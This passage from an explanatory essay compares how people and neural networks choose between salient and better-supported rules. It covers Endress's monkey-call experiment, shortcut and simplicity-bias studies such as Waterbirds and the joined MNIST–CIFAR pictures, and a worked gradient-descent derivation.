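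The prediction is much weaker with memory noise. Suppose the learner remembers 90% of the triplets correctly and allows for the same amount of noise at the test. Both test items are then equally improbable under "ABB in syllables", and plain ABB is too improbable to affect the choice much. A learner that chose each item in proportion to its probability would choose the monkey calls about 56% of the time. Counting 16 sounds rather than 12 brings the figure even closer to 50%.

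People chose the monkey calls on 24.1% of trials, so this learner doesn't match their behaviour either. Something other than specificity made the wrong kind of sound seem worse than the wrong pattern, and salience is a reasonable name for it. But the experiment doesn't show that people learned "syllables only" *instead of* the repetition pattern. In the control experiment, people who had heard the same triplets recognised the pattern on 75.0% of trials, so many of them must have learned it. Endress assumes that people learn every rule they can. The main experiment is therefore weaker evidence about which rule people learn than about which violation they mind more.

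### Results that neither account explains well

Endress admits that his account cannot explain a study by Rebecca Gómez well. She played adults strings of three made-up words in which the first word determined the last. The middle word came from a set of 2, 6, 12 or 24 words. To keep the total exposure constant, she played each string 72 times when the set had 2 words but only 6 times when it had 24. The adults hardly learned the link between the first and last words when the middle word came from one of the smaller sets, but they learned it very well when it came from the set of 24. The number of distinct examples evidently mattered more than the number of repetitions.

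Frank and Tenenbaum's model reproduces this result if it misremembers 60% of the strings. But people should remember a string better after hearing it 72 times than after hearing it 6 times. When Endress adjusted the model to reflect this, it did best with 2 middle words, the opposite of what Gómez found. Frank says this problem also arises because the model counts each distinct string once, however often people hear it.

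In earlier experiments, eleven-month-olds learned rules about the consonants in short words, such as that both are voiced or both are unvoiced, from just four examples. They did worse if a pair of words happened to share something more specific, like the consonants *p* and *t*. In *Infant Learning is Influenced by Local Spurious Generalizations* (2016), infants heard 24 different words in random order, and after just a few such coincidences they showed no sign of learning the rule. A Bayesian learner with a perfect memory would have discarded "contains *p* and *t*" as soon as it heard a word without them. Infants may instead compare each word with the few they have just heard. In that case, a pattern could be salient because of the order of the examples, even if most of them contradict it.

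### Specificity or salience

Frank considers the question "specificity or salience" ill-posed. He argues that a theory of rule learning needs both, and that a probabilistic model can describe how people trade one off against the other. He mentions a model of language comprehension that already combines them.

Endress calls this approach important and promising, but says that modellers rarely follow it. For example, he notes that Frank and Tenenbaum set the rate at which their learners misremember what they hear to 10% in some simulations and to 40%, 60% or 80% in others. Frank defends adjusting the rate because the experiments differ in their materials and their participants' ages, and nobody has a full theory of how these affect memory. Endress's criticism would also apply to a measure of salience that modellers adjusted after seeing each result.

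The monkey experiment can't show how strong the trade-off is, because all 16 triplets fitted both rules. The only evidence against "syllables only" was that it allowed more triplets. A harder test, suggested by Gerken's exceptions, would mix in a few monkey-call triplets that follow the familiar pattern. These would contradict "syllables only" but not the pattern. If people still preferred syllables in the wrong pattern, salience would be overriding direct counterexamples and not just a difference in specificity. Neither Endress nor Frank reports such an experiment.

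## What salience means for a network and how to measure it

If winning a conflict test is the only evidence that a rule is salient, as in Endress's definition, the claim that people choose the more salient rule can't be false. If people had preferred the monkey calls to the syllables, the repetition pattern would have counted as more salient than the kind of sound.

Definitions for networks can be circular in the same way. Hermann and colleagues introduce availability as whatever makes a model more likely to use a feature than a purely statistical account would predict. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) calls one feature a shortcut relative to another if performance on conflicting examples shows that the model mistakenly relies on it more. Such a definition can help someone find and remove shortcuts, but it can't explain why the network took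 them.

The claim becomes testable when researchers set or measure salience before they look at the conflict test. For Waterbirds, Hermann and colleagues first inferred that the background was more available because networks relied on it too much. That inference works by elimination, so any other reason for excessive reliance would also count as availability. They then shrank the background or removed its colour to see whether networks would rely on it less. This step tested the inference, because reliance might have stayed the same.

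### Building availability into the data

Hermann and colleagues also generate artificial examples from two hidden numbers, *z*_s for the shortcut feature and *z*_c for the core feature. The sign of each number predicts the label. For a predictivity of 90%, the number averages 1.28 in one class and −1.28 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The network receives neither number directly. Instead, the program turns each one into a list of 100 numbers and adds the two lists together:

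*e*_i = α_i × *w*_i × *z*_i, for i = s or c

input = *f*_s(*e*_s) + *f*_c(*e*_c)

*w*_i is a random direction of length 1, and the amplification α_i sets how far the input moves when the hidden number changes. The function *f*_i is a small random network whose chosen number of layers is called the nesting. With no layers, *f*_i leaves the list unchanged. Each added layer makes the hidden number harder to recover.

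If the shortcut has an amplification of 64 and the core feature has 1, a change in the shortcut's hidden number moves the input 64 times as far as an equal change in the core feature's. But amplification doesn't add or destroy information. Without nesting, someone who knew the two directions could work out both hidden numbers exactly, so the statistically optimal classifier gives the same answers at any amplification. Experimenters can therefore change availability while holding support fixed.

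Amplifying a feature may not make it easier for a particular network to learn, which is why Hermann and colleagues call the formula a hypothesis about availability. Rescaling the data to have equal variance in every direction before training would remove the effect of amplification. Nesting is also hard to separate from amplification, because the layers squash their outputs to between −1 and 1, which limits the feature's size.

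Hermann and colleagues treat the number of pixels an object covers in a picture as its amplification. This works well for coloured circles and squares. But shrinking a bird in a photograph also leaves fewer pixels to show what kind of bird it is, so it may reduce the information as well as the availability.

### Decoding features from an untrained network

A network's starting weights make some features easier to extract than others. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, measured this with images that combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They passed the images through two image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, with random weights. They then trained a linear classifier, called a decoder, to predict the shape, texture or colour from the output of one layer.

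Before training, colour was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture. Hermann and Lampinen next trained networks on images in which two features predicted the label equally well. After training, colour was still easier to decode than shape, and shape easier than texture. In a third comparison, on strings of ones and zeros, the feature that was easier to decode before training influenced the network's answers more than its predictivity warranted.

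These predictions could have failed, so they avoid the circularity. But they covered only three pairs of features, and random guessing would get all three right one time in eight. Another limitation is that the image experiments measured how well a decoder could recover each feature after training, rather than which feature decided the network's answers. The two can differ, since in the experiment with ones and zeros, the decoder recovered the easy feature fairly well even when that feature was useless for predicting the label.

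The score also depends on the layer and the network. In AlexNet, features became harder to decode in the later, fully connected layers. On a second set of images, which showed large letters made of small letters, the decoder identified both the large and the small letter more than 60% of the time from one layer of AlexNet, but only about 25% of the time from ResNet-50.

Decodability and amplification can also give different results. In the artificial data without nesting, a linear decoder could recover both hidden numbers from the input, even if one feature were 64 times as large as the other. The two features would be equally decodable, but Hermann and colleagues expect a large difference in their availability.

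Researchers also use decoders, often called probes, on networks that have already learned from other data. This lets them measure how extractable a feature is before they train the network further, which is the relevant question for pretrained language models. One problem is that a powerful probe may learn to compute the feature itself from whatever information the network has preserved. Hermann and Lampinen also found that training made the feature that decided the label easier to decode and made others harder. Researchers can therefore use a probe to predict a network's choice only if they apply it before the training in question, because a probe applied afterwards partly measures the choice itself.

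### Counting the examples a feature needs

Another approach is to train a network on one feature alone and count how many examples it needs to learn it. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, used a task called k-parity, in which the input is a string of bits and the label depends on whether a hidden half of them contains an odd or even number of ones. The network has to find that half among 70 possible halves for 8 bits and 12,870 for 16 bits, so Paren treats a longer string as a less available feature.

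Paren compared a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a simple network in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, with a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. With 8,000 examples, the MLP reliably learned strings of up to 16 bits. With ten times as many, it learned up to 22 bits. The Transformer's results on 18-bit strings, where guessing gives 50%, were less straightforward:

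| Distinct training examples | Training accuracy, 10,000 steps | Test accuracy, 10,000 steps | Training accuracy, steps in proportion to examples | Test accuracy, steps in proportion to examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99% | 54% | 82% | 49% |
| 8,000 | 89% | 76% | 87% | 71% |
| 24,000 | 59% | 55% | 79% | 61% |
| 80,000 | 51% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

With 2,400 examples and 10,000 steps, the Transformer memorised the training set. With 80,000 examples, it learned almost nothing in the same number of steps, but it learned the rule perfectly when Paren trained it for ten times as long. The number of examples required to learn a feature therefore depends on the length of training. Someone who kept to 10,000 steps might conclude that no amount of data would be enough.

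Predictivity can distort this measure too. Both networks did worse when some labels were wrong, so a comparison should use features with equal predictivity. In Paren's experiments, noisy labels harmed the Transformer relatively less than the MLP, and longer strings harmed it more. The networks also differed in size, learning rate and regularisation (methods that discourage memorising), so the type of network may not be the only cause of these differences. A network may also fail to learn a feature when another is present, even if it easily learns that feature alone.

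The length of a parity string is only one measure of simplicity. Paren lists several others, including the fewest straight pieces needed to form the boundary between the classes, the size of the smallest network that can learn the feature, and the length of the shortest program that could compute it. Researchers haven't agreed on which measure to use. Paren expects them to be closely correlated outside carefully constructed examples, but the dispute between salience and support relies heavily on such examples.

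### Alignment with the neural tangent kernel

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, propose a measure that can be applied to photographs. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is a function that says how a training step on one input changes the network's output on another. Lim and colleagues collect its values for every pair of training inputs in a table *K*, and write *g* for the list of labels, each +1 or −1, that a feature would give to those inputs. They define availability as

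*A* = *g*ᵀ*Kg* / (‖*g*‖² ‖*K*‖)

The numerator adds the kernel values for pairs of inputs with the same feature label and subtracts those for pairs with different labels. The denominator corrects for the number of inputs and the overall size of the kernel values. The score is high if a training step that moves the output on one input towards its feature label also moves the outputs on other inputs towards theirs. High-scoring features line up with the kernel eigenvectors that have the largest eigenvalues, which are the patterns the network learns fastest.

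For a one-layer linear network, the kernel is the dot product of the two inputs. Suppose the bird contributes +1 or −1 to the input and the background contributes +2 or −2. If bird and background match in half of the pictures, the background's alignment is 0.97 and the bird's is 0.24, so the measure reflects the background's larger size.

If the bird and background match in 95% of the pictures, the bird's alignment rises to 0.88 and the background's to 0.99, although neither feature changes in size. Because the two labels agree on most pictures, the strong background feature also raises the bird's alignment.

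Lim and colleagues similarly found that the alignment of a shortcut label rose as its correlation with the correct label rose. Alignment therefore depends on support, so researchers can't use it to show that availability stayed the same while they varied predictivity.

Their test on Waterbirds is also partly circular. Lim and colleagues built the "shortcut label" from a trained network's majority prediction for each combination of bird and background. This label is "waterbird" only for waterbirds on water. It differs from the correct label only for waterbirds on land, and the network classified 47% of those as waterbirds. The shortcut label did have a higher alignment than the correct label, but the network's behaviour had determined which label they measured. In a simpler test with coloured digits, they based the shortcut label on colour alone. It again had a higher alignment than the correct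 label, so the result doesn't depend entirely on deriving the label from the network's predictions.

The measure can also fail. When Lim and colleagues made the birds smaller and trained a network from random weights, the label based on the background alone always had a lower alignment than the correct label, but the network's final answers were closer to the background label. The network had first learned to call every bird a landbird, the more common class, and the correct label was closer to that answer than the background label was. Alignment therefore reflected what the network learned early rather than which label most influenced its final answers.

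### A repetition that infants notice

Availability also depends on what a network has learned before. Lim and colleagues used images of dogs and cats in which most of the cats were dark and most of the dogs were light. They found that for a network that started from random weights, a label based partly on colour had a higher alignment than the correct label. The correct label had the higher alignment for a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that includes dogs and cats. The networks' answers differed accordingly. The images were the same for both networks, so the images alone cannot explain the difference.

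Learners differ in a similar way on repetition patterns. In a 1999 experiment by Gary Marcus and colleagues, seven-month-olds heard sequences such as *la-di-la* or *la-di-di* for about two minutes. They then reacted differently to new syllables depending on whether these followed the familiar pattern. A simple recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, failed to generalise in this way. Several researchers proposed networks that they said could, but others reported being unable to reproduce some of those results.

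Weyde and Kopparti (2018), in *Modelling Identity Rules with Neural Networks*, tested four common types of network on triplets made from twelve letters, using six letters for training and the others for validation and testing. All the networks fitted their training data perfectly. On new letters, they distinguished ABA or ABB from other patterns with 50% to 55% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. When predicting the third letter, they had 0% accuracy because they mostly predicted letters from the training set.

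The networks received each letter as a separate input unit that was either on or off. The units for the new letters had never been on in training, so gradient descent had never adjusted the weights leading out of them. But this can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy stayed at 50% even when Weyde and Kopparti used the same letters in training and testing, with *ede* in one and *ded* in the other. An *e* in the first position and an *e* in the third are unrelated inputs to such a network, with nothing to mark them as the same letter. When they added units that compared the letters directly, networks with a suitable version of these units learned the patterns perfectly.

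The rule was always within the networks' capacity, but it wasn't readily available to them. The added units do the same job as the repetition detector in Frank and Tenenbaum's models.

The networks' results are hard to compare with the infants'. Infant studies test for a reliable difference in behaviour, and a network that was right 55% of the time might also show one over enough trials. The infants also had seven months of experience, while the networks started from random weights and could learn from at most 30 different ABA triplets. These 2018 results don't establish what large pretrained models can do.

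### Texture and shape

Many image networks seem to find texture more salient than shape, while people mostly go by shape. The standard evidence comes from a conflict test that Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2019. A computer program gives an object from one category the texture of another, producing something like a cat with an elephant's skin. As *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes the score,

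shape bias = answers matching the shape / (answers matching the shape + answers matching the texture)

Shape bias excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. A network that chose the shape 60 times, the texture 40 times and something else 900 times would have a shape bias of 60%, the same as one that chose the shape 600 times and the texture 400 times.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that standard networks such as ResNet-50 choose the texture on 70–80% of trials. But the paper questions what this score measures, because in the usual test images the texture covers the background as well as the object. Removing the background texture raised ordinary networks' shape bias as much as training on images with altered textures does, even though the networks' knowledge of shape hadn't changed. This agrees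 with Hermann and colleagues' idea that a feature is more available when it covers more of the image.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) goes further and rejects the usual conclusion about convolutional neural networks (CNNs), a common type of image network. It argues that the "texture" in these images also contains colour, contours and parts of outlines, and that the design of the test may push networks towards texture and people towards shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) also shows examples where the texture contains information about shape. A network that chooses "texture" in the test could therefore be responding partly to local shape.

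Even a perfect version of this test wouldn't show that texture is salient. A network may rely on texture because it predicts ImageNet's labels better than shape does, and Hermann and Lampinen point out that nobody has controlled for this. In their own images, where shape and texture predicted the label equally well, shape was easier to decode both before and after training. They also cite an earlier experiment in which shape was easier to decode from the convolutional layers of an ImageNet-trained network.

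The difference between people and networks may also depend on what each has seen. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet* reports that networks become robust and rely on shape when their training imitates the development of human vision. It measures reliance on shape with the disputed conflict test, so a second measure would make the result more convincing. By 2026, it was still fair to say that many standard networks classify the test's images differently from people, but not that texture is simply more salient to networks.

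### A rule with two exceptions

The same thing is sometimes easy for both people and networks. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 207 people to sort pictures of eight bugs into "good" and "bad". The bugs differed in their wings, antennae and body pattern. One of these features gave the right answer for six bugs, and the other two bugs were exceptions. For each participant, the researchers trained a small network on the same 240 trials that person saw, in the same order.

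People and networks both learned the rule first. When rule-following bugs and exceptions were mixed throughout training, 48% of people were using only the rule in the third of five blocks, and 25% had also learned the exceptions. In the first block, people were right about only 44% of the exceptions, which is worse than guessing, because they applied the rule to those bugs too. All 63 networks trained in this condition also fell below chance on the exceptions. The networks typically reached 60% accuracy on the rule-following bugs after 48 trials and on the exceptions after 144.

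This is only limited evidence for salience over support. The rule used the only feature that did better than chance on its own, so it was the best supported of the one-feature rules. Rubruck and colleagues also randomised which physical feature was useful, so the result can't have come from one feature, such as the wings, being especially noticeable. People and networks both tended to start with a rule that needs only one feature.

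Still, they kept that rule longer than the evidence justified. By the end of the first block, an ideal learner with perfect memory would favour "the rule plus two exceptions" over "the rule is right 75% of the time" by about 500 billion to 1. People forget, though, and a network adjusts its weights only a little on each trial.

The learning curves match closely partly because Rubruck and colleagues chose the networks' learning rate, internal noise and rate of random errors to fit people's accuracy. Their second experiment was a better test, because they kept the learning rate and noise from the first and refitted only the rate of random errors. They first trained 1,027 people, and a network for each, on either a one-feature rule or a rule that required combining two features. All of them then learned the task with exceptions, which were either mixed in from the start or introduced gradually.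 Gradual introduction improved performance on the exceptions more for people and networks that had first learned the one-feature rule.

This experiment also measured salience in people before the main task. People tend to respond more slowly when a feature they are attending to changes from one trial to the next, so Rubruck and colleagues used these delays to estimate how strongly each person focused on the relevant feature during the first, one-feature task. People who focused on it more later benefited more from the gradual introduction of exceptions, but their focus didn't predict their overall accuracy on the final test.

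## Experiments that set an available feature against a more predictive one

In the bug experiment, people and networks first learned the best-supported rule that used a single feature, so their preference for it was not evidence against the Bayesian view. A preference between two features that predict the label equally well is not evidence against it either, as the example of the green diamonds and purple circles showed. An experiment can challenge the Bayesian view only if the learner relies on the easier feature even though the other one predicts the label better.

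### Two features that are never wrong

Hermann and Lampinen trained image networks on pictures in which one feature determined another. For example, every triangle might be red and every trapezoid orange, so a network could label every picture correctly using either shape or colour. Colour was easier to decode than shape both before and after training. In two of AlexNet's layers, a decoder recovered shape less accurately after training than before, although shape predicted every label.

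Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, reported a more extreme preference. They made 50,000 training pictures, each joining an image from MNIST (handwritten digits) to one from CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Every picture in one class combined a 0 with a car, and every picture in the other combined a 1 with a truck.

After training, they replaced one half of each test picture with a randomly drawn image of the same type, so that this half no longer indicated the label. They then scored how well each network still separated the classes, with 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for none. All four networks scored 1.00 with the photographs replaced, but only 0.50 to 0.52 with the digits replaced, so they evidently relied on the digits alone.

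Networks can learn to tell these cars from these trucks. GoogLeNet, one of the four, reached 95.4% accuracy with only the photographs. But it would still misread about one photograph in twenty, compared with hardly any digits. So although both halves determine the label, a Bayesian learner that allowed for its own mistakes would go by the digit whenever the two disagreed.

Shah and colleagues also built artificial data in which each input was a list of numbers. One number was easy to use because its sign indicated the class. The range of each remaining number was divided into five bands that alternated between the classes, so a network needed four cut-offs to use it. Networks trained without the easy number learned to use the banded ones and reached 100% accuracy, so an inability to read the banded numbers can't explain a preference for the easy one.

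A network trained on one easy number and 249 banded ones relied only on the easy number. The test replaced all 249 banded numbers together with those from a randomly drawn example. In about half of the test items, the banded numbers therefore indicated one class and the easy number indicated the other, and the network followed the easy number. This is a very strong preference, but each of the 250 rules fits every training label, so a learner with a strong enough prior for simple rules would behave the same way.

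These datasets are artificial because there is no general and rigorous definition of a feature, as Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. When an image is made of two joined pictures, experimenters can treat each half as a feature.

### Later work on the joined pictures

Two later papers report similar results. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on joined pictures with CIFAR-10 labels also relied mainly on the digits. In *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026), accuracy was 99.85% with random photographs and 48.05% with random digits. A training method meant to favour simpler functions barely changed either figure.

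In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained a small network on the joined pictures and looked inside it for information about the photographs. After ordinary training, swapping the digits between the classes reversed nearly all of the network's answers, while swapping the photographs changed almost nothing.

He then retrained the network from new random weights, but prevented gradient descent from using the directions that had mattered most in the previous round. He identified these from the largest singular values of each weight matrix, which show where the matrix amplifies its input most. After repeated rounds, the network learned to use the photographs, and swapping them caused errors on more than 70% of the pictures. The photographs had therefore contained usable information that the network did not learn to use in ordinary training.

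Yunis also trained a linear decoder on the middle layers to tell cars from trucks. It was right 65.1% of the time for networks from early rounds and 69.3% for networks from late rounds, compared with 50% for guessing. Yunis cautions that the decoder was nearly as powerful as the network itself, so both figures are probably too high. The gap between them is also about the same size as the reported spread for the late networks (3.9 percentage points). These results are therefore weak evidence that the early networks represented the photographs without using them. The evidence that networks ignore the photographs when they answer is much stronger.

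### An easy feature that is less reliable

Hermann and Lampinen also tested an easy feature against a more predictive one. Each input was a string of 32 bits. The first half contained a feature that a single linear layer could extract, and the second half contained one that required an XOR, which is true when exactly one of two bits is on. The difficult feature always had a predictivity of 90%, while the easy feature's predictivity varied from 50% to 100%.

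The network could learn the difficult feature, since it relied on that feature when the easy one was nearly useless. But by the time the easy feature's predictivity reached 80%, the network relied on it more than on the difficult one, even though the difficult one was better supported. If the two features' errors are independent, the best classifier follows the difficult feature whenever the two disagree.

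The training set had only 256 examples, though, and a learner has to find the right comparison among many before it can use the difficult feature. Until then, an easy rule that is right 80% of the time may be a sensible choice.

For their version, Shah and colleagues used about 40,000 examples and made the easy number uninformative in a tenth of them, so that it predicted the label with 95% accuracy. Each of the other numbers now had seven alternating bands and still fully determined the label. Networks trained on the same amount of data reached 100% test accuracy without the easy number, but only 94% to 95% with it. When the easy number was replaced with random values, the accuracy of the networks trained with it fell to chance.

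An easy feature had therefore made the networks worse at the task they were trained on. The test items came from the same distribution as the training items, so unusual test data can't explain the result. In training, the networks scored between 98.4% and 99.9%, more than they could have scored using the easy feature alone. They had apparently memorised most of the exceptions instead of learning any of the rules without exceptions.

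In about 4,000 of the examples, the easy number predicted the label no better than a coin toss, while any of the banded rules predicted it with certainty. The labels were therefore about 2^4,000 times more likely under a banded rule than under the easy rule, a factor with more than 1,200 digits. An ideal learner would prefer the easy rule only if its prior favoured that rule by an even larger factor.

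Shah and colleagues tried many combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and none solved the problem. They point out that some other form of gradient descent still might. The banded features are also unlike most features in photographs or text, so the experiment shows that a network can strongly favor a simpler feature over a better-supported one, but not how often this happens.

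### Measuring reliance against an optimal classifier

Hermann and colleagues used the two hidden numbers described earlier to vary predictivity and availability separately, keeping the core number's predictivity at 90%. Within each class, both numbers follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.6, so when one is misleading about the class, the other is more likely to be misleading too.

Each network saw 3,200 training examples. Hermann and colleagues then tested it on 900 inputs, built from every combination of 30 evenly spaced shortcut values and 30 evenly spaced core values. They measured its reliance on the shortcut as

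reliance = (2/*n*) × (|Σ *ŷ*_i sign(*z*_s,i)| − |Σ *ŷ*_i sign(*z*_c,i)|)

where *n* is the number of test inputs and *ŷ*_i is the network's answer to input *i*. With answers coded as 1 for one class and 0 for the other, the score runs from −1 to 1. A network that used only the shortcut would answer 1 on the 450 inputs with a positive shortcut value. The first sum would then be 450. The second would be 0, because half of those inputs have a positive core value and half a negative one. The reliance would be (2/900) × 450, or 1. A network that used only the core number would score −1.

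An ideal classifier would also use the shortcut to some extent, so Hermann and colleagues subtract its reliance:

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

They find the optimal classifier by linear discriminant analysis, which gives the best boundary between two classes when both follow bell curves of the same shape. The boundary is a straight line where a weighted sum of the two hidden numbers equals a fixed threshold.

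When both features were 90% predictive, networks preferred the more available one. Hermann and colleagues report that networks could even prefer a less predictive shortcut if it was available enough. Their example is a network with a bias of 0.53.

### What a shortcut bias means

The formula for the optimal weights shows why a positive bias does not always mean that the network prefers the shortcut. The table below gives the weights and accuracies that follow from Hermann and colleagues' settings.

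| Shortcut's predictivity | Best weight on shortcut (core = 1) | Optimal reliance | Accuracy of optimal classifier | Accuracy with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.00 | 0 | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| 85% | 0.41 | −0.7 | 90.7% | 90.2% |
| 80% | 0.09 | −0.9 | 90.1% | 88.2% |
| 70% | −0.25 | −0.9 | 90.6% | 84.4% |

If both features have a predictivity of 90%, the optimal reliance is 0, so a network with a bias of 0.53 clearly relies more on the shortcut. If the shortcut's predictivity is 85%, the same bias means a reliance of about −0.2. That network uses the shortcut far more than is optimal but still relies slightly more on the core feature. The bias therefore measures *excess* reliance on the shortcut, and only the reliance score shows which feature the network uses more.

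At a predictivity of 70%, the best weight on the shortcut is negative, even though the shortcut alone gives the right label more often than not. Because the errors in the two numbers are positively correlated, the shortcut is useful mainly for estimating the core number's error. A learner that simply picked the more predictive feature would miss this. Comparing networks with an optimal classifier therefore tests how well they combine evidence, whereas Endress tested which of two rules people choose.

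A bias can also have very little effect on accuracy. With the shortcut at 85%, a network that gave both numbers equal weight would have a bias of nearly 0.5 but lose only half a percentage point of accuracy, or about 15 of the 3,200 training examples. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, changing features would have improved accuracy much more, by about one test item in twenty.

### Depth, nonlinearity and size

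Hermann and colleagues next varied the network. Deeper networks had a larger bias when the shortcut had 64 times the core feature's amplification but a predictivity of only 85%. In another comparison, both features had a predictivity of 90% and the shortcut had 32 times the amplification. Linear networks, whose units just pass on weighted sums, had relatively little bias, and networks whose units applied a nonlinear function (ReLU or tanh) had more. Even a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias.

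The linear and nonlinear networks learned from the same data and started from the same weights, so a lack of evidence in the data can't explain the difference. The comparison favours the linear networks, because the optimal boundary is a straight line and they can learn only straight boundaries, while the nonlinear networks also have to rule out curved ones. But this advantage alone wouldn't explain why the nonlinear networks' errors lean towards the more available feature.

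Nesting the core feature more deeply than the shortcut, which made it harder to decode, also increased the bias. This result is harder to interpret because the optimal classifier received the hidden numbers directly, while the network had to recover them from the transformed input.

Hermann and colleagues tested the idea on images by drawing a circle and a square at random positions. The shortcut number set the circle's colour, and the core number set the square's. When the two colours were equally predictive, a ResNet-18 relied more on the circle's colour as the circle grew. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the network had a shortcut bias even when the circle's colour was less predictive.

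The square covered about 400 pixels, which is plenty to show a colour, so a failure to detect the square is unlikely to explain why the network relied on the circle. This makes the experiment easier to interpret than most tests with photographs.

### Birds and faces

Hermann and colleagues kept the bird's predictivity at 99% in Waterbirds and varied the background's. They trained a ResNet-18 on about 1,200 photographs and tested it on pictures where bird and background agreed and on pictures where they conflicted. As the background became more predictive in training, accuracy rose steeply on the matching pictures and fell steeply on the conflicting ones, while a Bayes-optimal classifier's accuracy would have changed far less.

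They found a similar pattern in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The network had to predict whether a face was labelled "attractive", and the other feature was whether the person was smiling. These two features are less clearly separate, since a smile may be part of why someone calls a face attractive.

The optimal curves account for how predictive the features are, but not for how hard they are to recognise. Suppose a network trained on 1,200 photographs identifies the bird correctly only 80% of the time, while the background is easy to identify and has a predictivity of 90%. If the errors from the two features are independent, the network should follow the background whenever they conflict, as would a Bayesian who was bad at recognising birds.

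Hermann and colleagues' changes to the photographs don't fully remove this problem. Networks classified more of the conflicting pictures by the bird when the background had patches missing, was covered with noise, or had its fine detail filtered out. Unlike changes to the bird's size, these changes leave the bird as it was. But they make the background harder to identify, so a learner that allowed for its own errors in identifying it would also rely on it less.

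They found the same tendency when they trained only the final layer of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Pretraining reduced the effect of some of the changes, perhaps because the network had already learned to ignore that kind of variation. The photographs show that availability matters in realistic images, but the artificial data provide better evidence that it can outweigh support, because their features are equally recoverable in principle and the optimal answer is known.

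### Too little training?

A network might rely on an easy feature only because training stopped too soon. Hermann and colleagues trained their standard network for 100 passes through the data (5,000 steps), and a less available feature might take longer to learn. Shah and colleagues stopped training once the loss was very low, which could also have kept a network from learning a harder feature.

But longer training doesn't always help. Yunis usually trained for 2,000 passes, and the network still ignored the photographs in the first round. The features in that experiment were equally predictive, so switching between them couldn't have improved accuracy. Switching can improve accuracy when the easy feature is less predictive and the network hasn't memorised the exceptions. A better test would train a network under those conditions for much longer and record when, if ever, it switched. It would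 also vary the number of distinct examples, which most of these experiments keep fixed.

### A network version of the monkey test

All these experiments compare features by how well they predict a label. Endress's experiment instead compared two rules that both fitted every example, one more specific and the other more salient. We can't repeat it with an image classifier, because the classifier's loss does not reward specificity. We would need a network that predicts sequences, trained on ABB triplets of syllables. The test would compare the probability the network gives to monkey calls in the ABB pattern with the probability it gives to syllables in the AAB pattern.

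A simple version of this test would be misleading, because a network that had never been trained on monkey calls would likely assign them a very low probability, whatever it had learned about repetition. The networks that Weyde and Kopparti trained on letter triplets almost never predicted letters that were absent from their training data, and the same would likely happen with the calls. The experimenter could avoid this problem by first training the network on random sequences of both syllables and calls, so that it learned to predict both.

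The experimenter could then add a few ABB triplets of monkey calls to the syllable triplets, like the counterexamples suggested earlier for people. If the network still gave syllables in the wrong pattern a higher probability than calls in the familiar one, even after long training on many distinct examples, it would be favouring the kind of sound over a better-supported rule.

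## Why gradient descent favours available features

In several of the experiments with artificial data, networks relied on an easy feature more than its predictivity justified. Gradient descent could cause this in two ways. It may learn the easy feature first and need more time for the harder one, in which case enough training would bring the network's reliance on each feature into line with its predictivity. Or it may keep favouring the easy feature however long training lasts, in which case the network's final reliance on each feature depends on more than predictivity.

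### Why the available feature comes first

A linear model with two inputs is enough to show the effect. Let *z*_s and *z*_c be independent hidden numbers for the shortcut and the core feature, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The model receives *a*_s*z*_s and *a*_c*z*_c, where *a*_s and *a*_c are the amplifications, and it has to predict

target = 0.6 *z*_s + 0.8 *z*_c

The core number has more support, since it accounts for 64% of the variation in the target and the shortcut for 36%. The model multiplies its inputs by weights *w*_s and *w*_c, so it effectively puts a coefficient of *c*_s = *w*_s*a*_s on the shortcut number and *c*_c = *w*_c*a*_c on the core number. Half the average squared error is then

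loss = ½(*c*_s − 0.6)² + ½(*c*_c − 0.8)²

The slope of this loss with respect to *w*_s is *a*_s(*c*_s − 0.6). Gradient descent with very small steps therefore changes *w*_s at a rate of *a*_s(0.6 − *c*_s). Since *c*_s moves *a*_s times as fast as *w*_s,

rate of change of *c*_s = *a*_s²(0.6 − *c*_s)

If both weights start at zero, the solution is

*c*_s(*t*) = 0.6 × (1 − exp(−*a*_s²*t*)) and *c*_c(*t*) = 0.8 × (1 − exp(−*a*_c²*t*))

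where *t* is the step size times the number of steps. The amplification counts twice. A larger input makes the slope steeper, and it also makes the same change in the weight move the output further.

With *a*_s = 4 and *a*_c = 1, the coefficients develop like this:

| *t* | Shortcut coefficient (target 0.6) | Core coefficient (target 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| 1.39 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
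| 3.00 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

By the time the model has learned 95% of the shortcut coefficient, it has learned only 17% of the core coefficient. It ranks the two features in the wrong order until *t* reaches 1.39, more than seven times as long as it took to reach that point.

Larger steps can't remove the gap, because the shortcut feature limits the step size and therefore how quickly the model can learn the core feature. With a step size of 1/16, the shortcut coefficient is correct after one step, while the core coefficient needs 47 steps to get 95% of the way. With a step size above 1/8, the shortcut coefficient overshoots by more each time and training diverges.

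But both coefficients reach the right values. In this model, availability determines the order of learning and has no effect on the final result.

### Eigenvalues as learning speeds

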